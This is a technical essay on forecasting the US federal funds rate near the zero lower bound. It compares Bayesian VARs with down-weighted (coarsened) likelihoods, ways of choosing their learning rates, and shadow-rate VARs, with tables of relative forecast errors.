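They first rewrite the VAR so that each equation also contains the current values of the variables listed before it. This makes the errors independent across equations, so the likelihood becomes a product with one factor per equation, and each factor can be raised to its own power. The usual conjugate prior no longer works, because it ties the tightness of all the equations together. They replace it with Joshua Chan's asymmetric conjugate prior, which has two tightness parameters per equation, one for the variable's own lags and one for the lags of the other variables. The posterior still has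 a closed form. They also cut the number of lags from thirteen to two, so an equation of the three-variable model has at most nine coefficients instead of 40. The prior matters far less in such a small model, which makes the two versions hard to compare directly.

To choose the learning rates, they use SafeBayes, an algorithm by the statisticians Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen. For each equation, it works as follows:

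1. Take a learning rate from the grid 0.05, 0.10, and so on up to 1.
2. Find the two tightness parameters that maximise the coarsened marginal likelihood at that rate.
3. Go through the sample month by month. At each month, compute the posterior means of the coefficients and the error variance from the data up to that point.
4. Put these means into a normal density for the following month. The loss is minus the logarithm of that density at the value that actually occurred.
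5. Add up the losses, and keep the learning rate with the smallest total, along with its tightness parameters.

The first estimation sample has 390 months, so this takes nearly 8,000 posterior updates per equation, which would be impractical if each one needed simulation. The tightness in step 2 comes from the whole estimation sample, so the monthly predictions aren't strictly out of sample. Grünwald and van Ommen showed that a seemingly simpler method, putting a prior on the learning rate and estimating it together with the coefficients, tends to give a rate close to one even when the model is badly wrong.

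Huber and Marcellino checked whether the chosen learning rate reflects how wrong the model is. They simulated datasets of 500 observations from a small VAR, with shocks ranging from very heavy-tailed to nearly normal. The average learning rate rose from about 0.44 with the heaviest tails to about 0.57 with nearly normal shocks. The rate should rise as the model becomes more accurate, but 0.57 is far below one for a model that is almost correct. A low learning rate on real data is therefore weak evidence that the model is seriously flawed.

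On US data, the learning rates were well below one throughout, and lowest for inflation and the federal funds rate. Before the pandemic they moved little and without a clear pattern, even though the funds rate spent seven of those years at the bound. The unemployment equation's rate dropped sharply in 2020. This is probably because SafeBayes adds up one-month losses over the whole sample since 1967. Small errors add little to that total, even when they recur every month, while the jump in unemployment in spring 2020 added a great deal. If so, SafeBayes detects outliers better than it detects a rate that is stuck.

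### Whether the learning rate matters in a large sample

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove a result that seems to undermine this approach. As the sample grows, the forecast distribution from a tempered posterior converges to the one a forecaster gets by plugging in the best-fitting coefficients. This holds for every learning rate within a fixed range above zero, so in the limit they all give the same forecasts. The proof requires the posterior to concentrate around one set of coefficients as data accumulate, but it doesn't require the model to be correct.

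In simulated data from a normal distribution with an unknown mean, the choice of learning rate mattered in small samples. Once the sample was moderately large, accuracy was essentially the same over a wide range of the rates tried, which ran from 0.01 to 100, so no single rate was clearly best. For data with only two possible outcomes, the choice still made a difference in some simulated data sets of 100 observations.

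If the learning rate is fixed, however small it is, the data eventually outweigh the prior as the sample grows. In the autoregression, if the forecaster keeps the learning rate at 0.07 and the prior unchanged but has ten times as much data, which would take 275 years to collect, the data's weight rises from 57 to 93 percent. The twelve-month forecast then rises back from 1.02 to 1.51 percent.

This result doesn't apply to the 2023 version of the coarsened VAR, because its learning rate falls as the sample grows. With $\alpha = 25$ and 3,300 months, the learning rate is 0.0075, the data get 59 percent of the weight, and the forecast is 1.04 percent, almost the same as with 330 months. McLatchie and colleagues extend their theorem to learning rates that shrink to zero, but only if the sample size times the learning rate still grows without limit. Here that product can't exceed 25. They note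 that coarsened posteriors "explicitly prohibit posterior concentration" and so fall outside their assumptions. Miller and Dunson consider this lack of concentration a strength, since more data from a distorted source can't remove doubt about the distortion.

The 2025 version lacks this protection because its grid of learning rates, from 0.05 to 1, is a fixed range above zero, as the theorem assumes, and nothing makes the learning rate fall as the sample grows. At the lowest rate, the effective sample grows from about 20 months at the end of 1999 to 34 at the end of 2023. This may not matter in practice for a long time, since 34 months is still a small sample and the largest VAR in that paper has 27 variables and at least 55 coefficients per equation. The theorem shows that the benefit of a fixed learning rate comes from having little data relative to the size of the model and will fade as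 samples lengthen, but it doesn't show that coarsening is useless for monthly macroeconomic data.

### Tempering against a tighter prior

A simpler way to move a Bayesian VAR towards the random walk is to tighten the Minnesota prior. For point forecasts one month ahead, the two are equivalent. Dividing both brackets of the posterior-mean formula by $\zeta$ gives

$$\bar{A} = \left(X'X + (\zeta V)^{-1}\right)^{-1}\left(X'X\,\hat{A} + (\zeta V)^{-1}A_0\right)$$

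which is the formula of an ordinary Bayesian VAR with the prior covariance $\zeta V$. A learning rate of 0.07 gives the same coefficients as leaving the data at full weight and multiplying every prior standard deviation by 0.27. Point forecasts for longer horizons can differ somewhat, because they depend on powers of uncertain coefficients.

The posterior variance of the coefficients is 14 times as large under tempering as under the equivalent tighter prior. In the autoregression with a standard error of 0.0067 and the original prior, both methods give a coefficient of 0.983, but its posterior standard deviation is 0.019 under tempering and 0.005 under the tighter prior. The probability that the coefficient is above one is therefore 18 percent under tempering and less than 0.1 percent under the tighter prior. When the rate is far below its average, a coefficient above one makes the forecast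 keep falling, here to below zero. Tempering also shrinks the effective sample used to estimate the shock variance, which makes the tails of the forecast distribution even heavier.

Wide forecast distributions are useful when the main risk is an outlier, like the unemployment figures of 2020. At the zero lower bound, standard VARs already produce forecast distributions that are too wide, so tempering may improve the centre of the forecast but do little to improve its spread.

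Miller and Dunson argue that a different prior could not replace coarsening, because the likelihood overwhelms any given prior as the sample grows. A more cautious prior therefore gives no lasting protection against a flawed likelihood. They add that a prior should express what someone believes before knowing what kind of data will arrive. Beliefs about a person's height, for example, do not depend on whether the evidence will be a measurement or a guess from a photograph.

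Neither argument is decisive for a VAR. A forecaster can tighten the prior as the sample grows, and the covariance $\zeta_T V$ does this. Economists also use the Minnesota prior more to reduce forecast errors than to express beliefs, and they routinely tune its tightness to the data. Miller and Dunson point out that, at a given level of model complexity, coarsening barely changes the bias of parameter estimates unless the prior is strong. The shift towards the random walk therefore comes mainly from the Minnesota prior, and the learning rate determines how much the prior influences the forecasts.

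A simulation in Huber and Marcellino's 2025 paper supports this view. They generated 200 observations from a linear VAR with normal shocks, so the model they then estimated had no misspecification to correct. With 27 variables, coarsening still reduced the mean squared error by 4 percent at one month, 10 percent at one quarter and 4 percent at one year. The gain therefore most plausibly came from stronger shrinkage of a model with too many coefficients. With three variables, where overfitting is a smaller problem, coarsening made the forecasts 1 to 4 percent worse.

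Tempering does add a reason to choose a tight prior. In an ordinary Bayesian VAR, the forecaster usually sets $\lambda$ by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is sensible if the model is correct. If the model is wrong, this criterion can select a prior that is too loose, because the extra freedom helps the model compensate for its misspecification. Coarsening changes the criterion so that it selects a tighter prior.

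A forecaster can also directly change the criterion for choosing the tightness of a Bayesian VAR's prior. Huber and Marcellino report that Oriol González-Casasús and Frank Schorfheide (2025) propose using a loss function that is robust to misspecification and suited to the purpose, whether forecasting or measuring the effects of shocks. Since the tightness determines the one-month point forecast, their approach could in principle produce any such forecast that tempering does, without changing the likelihood. The 2023 paper compares coarsened VARs with ordinary ones whose $\lambda$ is set by the marginal likelihood. A comparison with a VAR whose prior is deliberately tight would show whether tempering itself contributes anything to the point forecasts.

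### Ways of choosing the learning rate

Miller and Dunson suggest plotting the model's fit against its complexity for a range of values of $\alpha$, and choosing the point after which more complexity improves the fit only slightly. Huber and Marcellino turn this into a rule. They measure fit by the ordinary likelihood at the posterior mean, and complexity by the number of coefficients whose size exceeds 0.01. They draw a straight line from the point for $\alpha = 25$ to the point for an infinite $\alpha$, and pick the value of $\alpha$ whose point lies farthest from that line.

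They tested the rule on artificial economies by comparing the estimated effects of shocks with the true ones. In the eight settings where the VAR was wrong, the rule reduced the average error by 23 to 47 percent relative to an ordinary Bayesian VAR. In the one setting where the VAR was right, the rule increased the error by 66 percent, though this was less harmful than a fixed $\alpha$ of 25, which tripled it.

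Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, propose a method that needs much less computing than SafeBayes when each posterior requires simulation. The forecaster fits the model at several learning rates, simulates new data sets from each fit, and checks whether the actual data fit unusually badly compared with the simulated data. The method selects the lowest learning rate that passes this check at the 10 percent level. It improved predictions when they applied it to a model of how word meanings change over time. They call the work exploratory and warn that it is easy to construct cases where the method fails.

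Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, shows that linear regression with normal errors is one such case, and a very common one. With known error variance and a flat prior, the check gives the same result at every learning rate. With unknown variance and the standard uninformative prior, the result depends on the learning rate, the number of observations and the number of regressors, but not on the data. So the forecaster could work out the selected rate before seeing any data, and it is usually the lowest on the grid. In Le's simulations, the resulting 90 percent forecast intervals contained the outcome 97 to 99 percent of the time and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from other methods.

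Each equation of a VAR with normal errors is a regression of this kind, but Le's exact result doesn't hold for informative priors such as the Minnesota prior. The check is still a poor guide under such a prior, because it mostly detects conflict between the prior and the data rather than a flaw in the model. For a VAR near the zero bound, a low learning rate chosen this way would therefore not be evidence that the data deserve little weight.

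Le recommends judging learning rates by how well they predict data left out of the estimation. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, develop this idea by putting a prior on the learning rate and updating it with the held-out data, which gives a distribution of plausible rates instead of a single number. They score the held-out observations one at a time to find a rate that predicts well, and jointly to find one that gives a good account of the coefficients. Once the estimation sample is large, scoring observations one at a time provides little information about the learning rate, for the reason that McLatchie and colleagues gave.

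Huber and Marcellino mention a simple way to choose $\alpha$ for the VAR, which is to find the best value in the first part of the evaluation period and then keep it. They report that models which did well early on rarely failed later. But for the funds rate, the evaluation period starts in July 2001, more than seven years before the Fed reached the bound. A forecaster who used this method with data up to 2007 would have chosen a learning rate suited to an interest rate that still moved freely.

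## What the down-weighted models achieved on the federal funds rate

Giving the data less weight made Bayesian VARs much better at forecasting the funds rate one or three months ahead. In their 2023 paper, Huber and Marcellino cut the average error by about half or more compared with an ordinary Bayesian VAR of the same size. The gains at one year were less consistent, and in the 2025 revision, written with Scheckel, they shrank to a few percent in two of the three models. Neither version compares the forecasts with a random walk or with a model that includes the lower bound.

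Huber and Marcellino released the first version of their paper in April 2023 and the revision in September 2025. They changed the data, the model and how they scored forecasts, but the revision isn't an independent check on the first results.

### Errors cut by half in 2023

The data come from the monthly US database presented in McCracken and Ng's (2015) *FRED-MD*. Huber and Marcellino forecast one, three and twelve months ahead from July 2001 to July 2021, re-estimating the models each month on a growing sample. That period has 241 months, although they report 288, and the Fed kept the federal funds rate at the zero lower bound for about 100 of them.

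The medium model adds banks' total reserves, their non-borrowed reserves and the real money supply to the small model's three variables. The large model has fifteen variables, including industrial production, share prices, housing starts and the gap between long and short interest rates.

The benchmark is the ordinary fifteen-variable Bayesian VAR. With $\alpha = 25$, the strongest down-weighting they tried, the small model's mean absolute error is 0.23, 0.22 and 0.28 of the benchmark's at the three horizons. This looks like a reduction of more than 70 percent, but the benchmark is weak. The ordinary three-variable VAR, with the data at full weight, already scores 0.54, 0.57 and 0.48. A fairer comparison is between models of the same size:

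| Variables | Horizon | Relative error, $\alpha = 25$ | Relative error, ordinary BVAR | Reduction from down-weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 month | 0.23 | 0.54 | 57% |
| 3 | 3 months | 0.22 | 0.57 | 61% |
| 3 | 12 months | 0.28 | 0.48 | 42% |
| 6 | 1 month | 0.32 | 0.74 | 57% |
| 6 | 3 months | 0.31 | 0.74 | 58% |
| 6 | 12 months | 0.38 | 0.52 | 27% |
| 15 | 1 month | 0.51 | 1.00 | 49% |
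| 15 | 3 months | 0.49 | 1.00 | 51% |
| 15 | 12 months | 0.47 | 1.00 | 53% |

These gains are still large, but most of the improvement comes from using three variables instead of fifteen. At one month, that change accounts for 46 points of the 77 percent reduction, and down-weighting accounts for the other 31. At one year, the figures are 52 and 20 points. Down-weighting the fifteen-variable model makes it only slightly more accurate than the ordinary three-variable model.

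A forecaster in 2001 couldn't have known that 25 would be a good choice for $\alpha$. This hardly matters in the small model, because the automatic rule based on fit and complexity gives almost the same errors (0.24, 0.22 and 0.28). In the larger models, the gain is smaller with the rule, whose one-month ratio is 0.40 with six variables and 0.62 with fifteen, compared with 0.32 and 0.51 for $\alpha = 25$. Errors in both larger models were still falling at 25, the lowest value tried, so a lower value might have done better.

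The gains don't depend on the pandemic. In results that stop in December 2019, down-weighting reduces the small model's error by 50, 56 and 38 percent. But including the pandemic exaggerates the small model's advantage over the large benchmark. Its one-year ratio is 0.39 without the pandemic and 0.28 with it, because the benchmark's average error rose by about 40 percent while the small model's stayed almost the same.

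### How close the forecasts were to no change

Huber and Marcellino examined the forecast distributions and concluded that the prior dominates, which leaves the predictions "tightly centered around the random walk forecasts". They say this improved accuracy throughout the evaluation period. They don't show the distributions or measure how far the predictions were from a no-change forecast.

The small model's inflation results indirectly support this. Between an $\alpha$ of 125 and 150, the one-month error ratio for the funds rate worsens sharply from 0.24 to 0.35, while the ratio for inflation improves from 0.96 to 0.89 at one month and from 1.07 to 0.89 at three months. Since the three equations share one tightness parameter, they probably all move away from the random walk together. Repeating the latest value is a good forecast for the funds rate but a poor one for inflation, which swings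 a lot from month to month.

The claim is harder to accept for the larger models. At $\alpha = 25$, the fifteen-variable model's one-month error is more than twice the three-variable model's, but the errors would be nearly equal if all three models were essentially predicting no change. The fifteen-variable model's forecasts must still depend a good deal on the data, which makes them less accurate.

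Huber and Marcellino plot the running total of one-month log scores, and the down-weighted models are ahead of the large benchmark throughout, including the years before the Fed first reached the lower bound. Their lead grows after the financial crisis and again in the pandemic. This suggests that staying close to the latest rate helps in general, because the funds rate is persistent, and helps more when the rate is stuck at the bound. Huber and Marcellino don't report errors separately for the months at the bound, so the size of the extra benefit is unknown.

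### Smaller and less certain gains in 2025

The revised exercise uses data from July 1967 to December 2023 and starts forecasting in January 2000. The models have three, nine and 27 variables. Huber and Marcellino score the forecasts by mean squared error and compare each down-weighted model with an ordinary Bayesian VAR of the same size, which makes the ratios easier to interpret than in 2023. For the funds rate, they are:

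| Horizon | 3 variables | 9 variables | 27 variables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 0.33 (not significant) | 0.71 (5% level) | 0.65 (1% level) |
| 3 months | 0.41 (not significant) | 0.84 (not significant) | 0.69 (1% level) |
| 12 months | 0.91 (not significant) | 0.89 (10% level) | 0.78 (not significant) |

"Not significant" here means not even at the 10 percent level. The Diebold–Mariano tests are one-sided: they test only for improvement, so they reach significance more easily than two-sided tests. Even so, the most impressive figure in the table, 0.33, has a p-value between 0.10 and 0.16. The average gain is large but very uncertain, so a few very large errors by the ordinary VAR probably account for much of it.

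Squaring the errors also makes the gains look bigger than absolute errors would. Taking the square root of the ratio puts the comparison in the same units as the rate. The small model's error is then 43 percent lower at one month, but the three models' errors are only 5, 6 and 12 percent lower at one year. The corresponding reductions in absolute error in 2023 were 42, 27 and 53 percent.

Several changes could explain the drop. With two lags instead of thirteen, the ordinary VAR overfits less, so there is less for down-weighting to correct. The evaluation period now also includes 2022 and 2023, when the Fed raised rates quickly and a year-ahead forecast of no change would have been far too low. Squared errors penalise such misses heavily. Because these changes were made together, the results don't show which mattered most.

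At one year, model size affected forecast accuracy more than the weight on the data did. The ordinary VAR's mean squared error is 0.17 with three variables, 0.23 with nine and 0.38 with 27. Down-weighting lowers the last two to about 0.20 and 0.30, which is still worse than the ordinary three-variable model. For point forecasts of the funds rate, the gain from down-weighting shrinks with the horizon in all three models, although Huber and Marcellino say in their conclusion that the gains are larger at longer horizons.

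### Forecasts that wobble while the rate stands still

Huber and Marcellino attribute the large short-term gains to the zero lower bound. They observe that the ordinary VAR's forecasts keep fluctuating from month to month even when the rate is stuck near zero, while the down-weighted model's median forecast moves much less. This is consistent with their earlier explanation, since a VAR forecast responds to every change in unemployment and inflation, while a random-walk forecast moves only when the rate itself does.

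Reducing the swings in a model's forecasts can lower the squared error a lot even if the forecasts are right on average. Suppose the rate stays at 0.10 percent and the forecasts alternate between −0.10 and 0.30. They average 0.10, but the mean squared error is 0.04. If the swings are half as large, it falls to 0.01. This could also be why the gain is largest at one month. At one year, errors also come from actual changes in the rate, which are usually much bigger than the swings.

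Down-weighting produces forecasts of no change only if the rate enters the model in the right form. In the main text, Huber and Marcellino say they transformed their series to be stationary, meaning that the series fluctuate around a stable average. For an interest rate, this would often mean using the monthly change. In the appendix, however, they list the funds rate in levels and explain that they keep most series other than prices in levels or logarithms to preserve the long-run relationships between them.

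With the rate in levels, the Minnesota prior implies no change. Applied to monthly changes, the same prior would predict that the last change repeats. After a fall from 0.35 to 0.10 percent, it would forecast −0.15 percent for the next month and −2.90 percent a year ahead. The appendix and the steadier forecasts both suggest that the rate was modeled in levels. But the prior on the intercept is very loose, so even with the slopes at their prior values, the forecast could drift up or down a little each month.

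### Density forecasts

The 2023 density results are also favourable. With $\alpha = 25$, the small model's average log score is higher than the ordinary small VAR's by 0.38 at one month, 0.58 at three months and 0.31 at one year. Huber and Marcellino describe small models with $\alpha$ between 25 and 100 as the best for the funds rate. That is true at the two longer horizons, but at one month the down-weighted fifteen-variable model scores slightly higher.

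In 2025, the average log score for the funds rate improves in every model and at every horizon, but Huber and Marcellino find an appreciable improvement during the bound years only in the nine-variable model. They call this striking because it seems at odds with the point forecasts. One likely reason is that tempering widens distributions that are already too wide near the floor. The appendix charts the year-ahead distributions of the ordinary and down-weighted VARs, with bands covering up to 99 percent of the probability. For the funds rate, the axes go down to about −60 percent with three variables and −80 percent with nine, so at least one of the two types of VAR must have produced distributions that included absurdly low rates.

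The 2025 averages are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. With 27 variables, the average gain at one year is 58.64 log points. Over roughly 277 forecasts, that would total about 16,000 points, but the axis of the cumulative chart stops at 500. The text describes the larger models' one-month gains as minor, although the table shows 2.64 points with 27 variables and only 0.39 with three. Unless the chart is cropped, one of these sets of numbers is wrong, so the density results for the funds rate deserve less confidence than the point forecasts.

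### Inflation and unemployment

Down-weighting helped forecasts of inflation and unemployment much less. In the small model of 2023, setting $\alpha = 25$ made inflation forecasts 13, 34 and 50 percent less accurate at the three horizons than those of the ordinary VAR of the same size. A milder setting, $\alpha = 250$, improved them by only 2 to 4 percent. For unemployment, $\alpha = 25$ reduced the error by 13, 16 and 8 percent, or by 4, 7 and 4 percent with the pandemic excluded.

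The density forecasts of unemployment were worse still. At the one-month horizon, the small model with $\alpha = 25$ scored almost 7 log points a month below its ordinary counterpart, compared with a difference of only 0.05 before the pandemic. This is surprising because the method is meant to protect against outliers. Choosing one $\alpha$ for the whole system because it suits the funds rate can make forecasts of other variables much worse.

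Separate learning rates removed most of the harm to inflation forecasts but didn't make them better overall. In the 2025 results, the squared-error ratios for inflation range from 0.95 to 1.20, and none shows a significant improvement. The ratios for unemployment are lower, from 0.79 to 0.93, but only one of the nine is significant at the 10 percent level.

The estimated learning rates don't predict where down-weighting helps. They were lowest for inflation and the funds rate, but down-weighting improved the funds rate forecasts most and the inflation forecasts hardly at all. The prior is the more likely explanation. Giving the data less weight improves a forecast only if the prior is a good forecast by itself, and a random walk suits the funds rate far better than it suits monthly inflation. The learning rates were higher in the larger models, which Huber and Marcellino attribute to the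 lower risk of omitting an important variable.

### The missing random-walk row

If a down-weighted VAR succeeds because its forecasts stay close to no change, the obvious comparison is with the no-change forecast itself. Neither version includes this comparison in its main tables or appendices. The gains over ordinary VARs can't establish whether the little information the model still takes from the data makes its forecasts better than a random walk, worse or no different. In the larger models of 2023, accuracy was still improving at the lowest weight on the data, which suggests that the data were making the forecasts worse, at least in those models.

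A reader can't fill in the missing row from the published errors. In 2023, the large benchmark has an average one-month error of 0.09, with no unit given, so the small down-weighted model's error is about 0.02. If these were percentage points, the model would have been much more accurate than a random walk. The Fed raised its target by 4.25 points between June 2004 and June 2006 and had cut it almost to zero by December 2008, a total movement of more than 8 points. Over 241 months, that is an average change of at least 0.03 points a month, which is also the minimum average error of a no-change forecast. A model that almost always predicted no change could hardly have done so much better, so the errors are probably in another unit, such as standard deviations of the series.

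Anyone adding a random-walk row would also have to decide which rate to carry forward. According to the St. Louis Fed's FRED page *Federal Funds Effective Rate (FEDFUNDS)*, the monthly series is an average of daily rates. Suppose the Fed cuts the rate from 1.00 to 0.50 percent in the middle of a month and then leaves it alone. The average is 0.75 percent for that month and 0.50 for the next. A no-change forecast based on the monthly average is 0.25 percentage points too high, while one based on the last daily rate is correct. The daily version would usually be harder to beat, and it uses only information available at the end of the month.

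Huber and Marcellino also don't test any models that include the bound, although they write in the 2025 version that forecasters should deal with it through models that switch between regimes or estimate a shadow rate. As an example of the shadow-rate approach, they cite work by Carriero and colleagues, including Marcellino. They compare the down-weighted VAR only with an ordinary VAR that ignores the bound, so their results can't show whether down-weighting is a good substitute for modelling it.

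## The case for modelling the bound: shadow-rate VARs

Coarsening down-weights the data to guard against flaws that a forecaster can't identify. At the zero lower bound, forecasters know one flaw exactly: the linear model leaves out the floor on the policy rate. They can add the floor to the model and keep the data at full weight. Coarsening would instead discount two kinds of useful evidence. The decades before 2008 show how the Fed responds to unemployment and inflation when it is free to move the rate, and a month at the bound shows that economic conditions called for a rate no higher than the floor.

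Carriero and colleagues presented a first model of this kind in 2021 and reworked it in *Shadow-rate VARs* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2023). The 2025 version of the 2021 paper compares three variants. All of their models forecast the funds rate much better than a linear VAR, but it is less clear how much of the gain requires a shadow rate.

### How a negative shadow rate delays lift-off

The models share the censoring equation introduced earlier, which goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Fischer Black:

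$$i_t = \max(0.25,\; s_t)$$

Carriero and colleagues set the bound at 0.25 percent, so they enter every lower reading of the funds rate as 0.25 when they estimate these models. They also tried a bound of 0.125 percent and got similar results.

The VAR describes the shadow rate, so its forecasts depend on how far below the bound that rate starts. In the simple autoregression from earlier, 97 percent of any gap to a 5 percent average survives into the next month. If the shadow rate starts at −1.5 percent, its median after $h$ months is $5 - 6.5 \times 0.97^h$. Raising all values below 0.25 to 0.25 doesn't change their order, so the median funds rate is the larger of 0.25 and the median shadow rate. The last column shows the same autoregression's forecast if it starts from the actual rate of 0.25 percent and ignores the bound.

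| Months ahead | Median shadow rate, % | Median funds rate, % | Linear forecast, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1.31 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 3 | −0.93 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 6 | −0.41 | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| 24 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 2.71 |

The shadow-rate model has the same upward pull as the linear one, but its median forecast stays at the bound for ten months because the shadow rate first has to rise from −1.5 to 0.25.

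The forecast distribution is also sensible, with no probability below the bound of 0.25 percent. If monthly shocks to the shadow rate have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the chance that the funds rate is above the bound is practically zero after three months, 7 percent after six and 66 percent after twelve. Otherwise, the rate is exactly at the bound.

### Which rate matters for the economy

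A model with two versions of the policy rate has to specify which of them affects the other variables. Households and firms borrow at actual rates. But the shadow rate may capture some of the effect of bond purchases and of promises about future policy, which the recorded funds rate can't show. The most general model in the 2025 version includes both. With $x_t$ for the variables other than the policy rate, and twelve monthly lags, it is

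$$x_t = b\,s^*_t + \sum_{j=1}^{12}\left(A_j x_{t-j} + B_j s_{t-j} + C_j i_{t-j}\right) + v^x_t$$

$$s_t = \sum_{j=1}^{12}\left(D_j x_{t-j} + E_j s_{t-j} + F_j i_{t-j}\right) + v^s_t$$

plus intercepts. The term $s^*_t$ is the distance of the current shadow rate below the bound, and it is zero when the bound doesn't bind. This is the forecasting form of the model in Mavroeidis's paper on identification at the bound. It lets the behaviour of the whole economy change there.

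The other variants set some of these coefficients to zero:

| Variant | Rates in the equations for other variables | Rates in the shadow-rate equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | Past shadow and actual rates, and the current shadow rate at the bound | Past shadow and actual rates |
| Non-structural | Past shadow and actual rates | Past shadow and actual rates |
| Restricted | Past actual rates | Past shadow rates |
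| Simple (2021 and 2023) | Past shadow rates | Past shadow rates |

The general model allows only one interest rate that reaches the bound. With several such rates, every combination of bound and unbound rates would be a separate regime, and the conditions for a unique solution would become complicated. The other variants allow any number of these rates, so Carriero and colleagues could add Treasury yields to them. The six-month and one-year yields also reached 0.25 percent, and each has its own shadow rate.

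The restricted model plausibly assumes that the Fed's past behaviour determines where it would like the rate to be, while spending and hiring respond to the rates people actually pay. It also has far fewer coefficients to estimate. In a 15-variable system, including both the actual and the shadow funds rate adds twelve coefficients to each equation, or 180 in total. The two rates were identical in all the post-war data before December 2008, so only months at the bound can separate their effects.

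### Estimating a rate that nobody observes

If the shadow rate were known in every month, this would be an ordinary Bayesian VAR. And if the coefficients were known, the forecaster could work out which shadow rates were plausible. The estimation method alternates between the two problems. From arbitrary starting values, it repeats these steps thousands of times or until enough draws have accumulated:

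1. Given the current coefficients and shock variances, draw a shadow rate for every month at the bound.
2. Treat those shadow rates as data and draw new VAR coefficients.
3. Given both, draw new shock variances, which can differ from month to month.

After an initial stretch, which the forecaster discards, the draws represent the posterior distribution of all the unknowns together.

The bound enters in step 1. Suppose that the other variables and the shadow rates of neighbouring months imply a normal distribution for one month's shadow rate, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The actual rate was at the bound of 0.25 percent, so the shadow rate can't have been higher than that. The method therefore draws from the part of the distribution below 0.25, which is called a truncated normal distribution. Here it contains 69 percent of the original probability and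 has a mean of about −0.25 percent. The draw depends on data for later months as well as earlier ones, because a very low shadow rate in June would have affected the data for July.

Drawing all the months together is harder. One approach is to draw an entire path and discard it if any month is above the bound. Carriero and colleagues give the example of the 85 months at the bound from December 2008 to December 2015. If each month independently had a 95 percent chance of falling below the bound, only about 1 percent of paths would be kept. Shadow rates move slowly, which raises the share somewhat. In the 2025 version, they draw the months one at a time while the coefficients are still far from their final values, and switch to whole paths later, when most paths are acceptable.

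In 2021, Carriero and colleagues tried a simpler method, which treats the funds rate at the bound as missing data and estimates it from the other variables. For much of 2009 to 2011, and again in 2020, the upper end of the estimated range rose well above the bound, even though the actual rate was stuck at the bound. Knowing that the rate was stuck therefore adds information that unemployment, inflation and bond yields don't supply. In the 2023 version, this information hardly changed the VAR's coefficients and had its effect mainly through the estimated variance of shocks to the shadow rate.

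To forecast, the program takes one draw of the coefficients, variances and recent shadow rates, and adds random shocks to compute next month's variables. It sets the funds rate to the larger of 0.25 and the new shadow rate, then feeds the results back into the equations to compute the following month. Repeating this for many draws gives a forecast distribution. In the restricted model, only the cut-off funds rate enters the other variables' equations, so those variables never respond to a negative shadow rate.

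### Forecasts made from 2010 to 2017

For the 2025 version, Carriero and colleagues re-estimated every model each month from January 2010 to December 2017 and forecast up to two years ahead. The benchmark is a linear VAR with the same variables and changing shock variances but no bound. The table shows funds rate forecast errors as ratios to the benchmark's errors.

| Model | Interest rates included | Mean absolute error at 6, 12 and 24 months | CRPS at 6, 12 and 24 months |
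| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 1 | 0.51, 0.63, 0.57 | 0.46, 0.57, 0.60 |
| Non-structural | 1 | 0.44, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.39, 0.51, 0.56 |
| Non-structural | 6 | 0.47, 0.60, 0.61 | 0.40, 0.49, 0.60 |
| Restricted | 6 | 0.40, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.35, 0.43, 0.55 |

The models with one interest rate have 15 variables and those with six have 20. Errors fall by 37 to 60 percent, and the density forecasts improve by about as much or more. All the gains are significant at the 10 percent level, except for those in absolute errors at twelve months in the first three rows. The gains at two years are notable because down-weighting helped little at one year in Huber and Marcellino's 2025 results. The two sets of ratios have different benchmarks and evaluation periods, though, so they don't show which method is better.

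The choice of years helps the general and non-structural models, which use both past shadow rates and past actual rates. Carriero and colleagues begin in 2010, when the rate had been at the bound for about a year, and acknowledge in a footnote that these two models had difficulty in 2009. This is unsurprising, because at the start of 2009 only one month in the sample could separate the two sets of coefficients. The restricted model and the simple model, which doesn't need to separate them, did better that year, so a forecaster who needed help as soon as the rate reached the bound would have been better off with fewer coefficients. In the 2023 version, which evaluates forecasts from 2009 to 2017, the simple model's absolute-error ratios were 0.13, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.40 at three, six, twelve and 24 months.

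Modelling the bound made little difference to forecasts of the rest of the economy. With one interest rate in the model, most of the ratios for other variables are within a few percent of one. The general model predicted housing starts 23 percent more accurately at two years, but its inflation forecasts were 7 to 13 percent worse. Dropping the term for the current shadow rate removed both the gain and the losses, and slightly improved the funds-rate forecasts. The estimated effects of that term were mostly small and always imprecise.

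Adding bond yields made a bigger difference. At two years, the non-structural model's density forecasts of many macroeconomic variables were 20 to 35 percent worse than the linear VAR's, as uncertainty about its extra coefficients accumulated. The restricted model avoided this and reduced the errors by 14 percent for unemployment and 15 percent for employment growth.

Earlier versions did more harm to forecast accuracy. In the 2021 results, the simple model's absolute error for capacity utilisation, the share of industrial capacity in use, was 17 percent higher than the linear VAR's at one year and 43 percent higher at two years. Still, a forecaster who cares mostly about the policy rate loses little by modelling the bound, and the restricted model seems to be the safest choice.

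### How much comes from cutting forecasts off at the bound

Part of the linear VAR's error comes from forecasts of negative rates. No sensible forecaster would publish these, and a forecaster could avoid them without using a shadow rate. Carriero and colleagues raise any outcome below 0.25 percent to 0.25 before scoring the forecasts, so when the rate is at the bound, a linear forecast of −0.50 percent counts as an error of 0.75 percentage points.

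The 2021 version tests a cheaper correction. Carriero and colleagues estimate an ordinary linear VAR, simulate its forecasts, and raise any interest rate below 0.25 percent to 0.25 before computing the next month. They call this the truncated VAR. The comparison uses 18 variables and forecasts made from January 2009 to September 2020. For the funds rate, the mean absolute errors relative to the uncorrected VAR are:

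| Months ahead | Truncated VAR | Simple shadow-rate VAR | Share of the shadow-rate gain that truncation achieves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 70% |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 59% |
| 12 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 44% |
| 24 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 35% |

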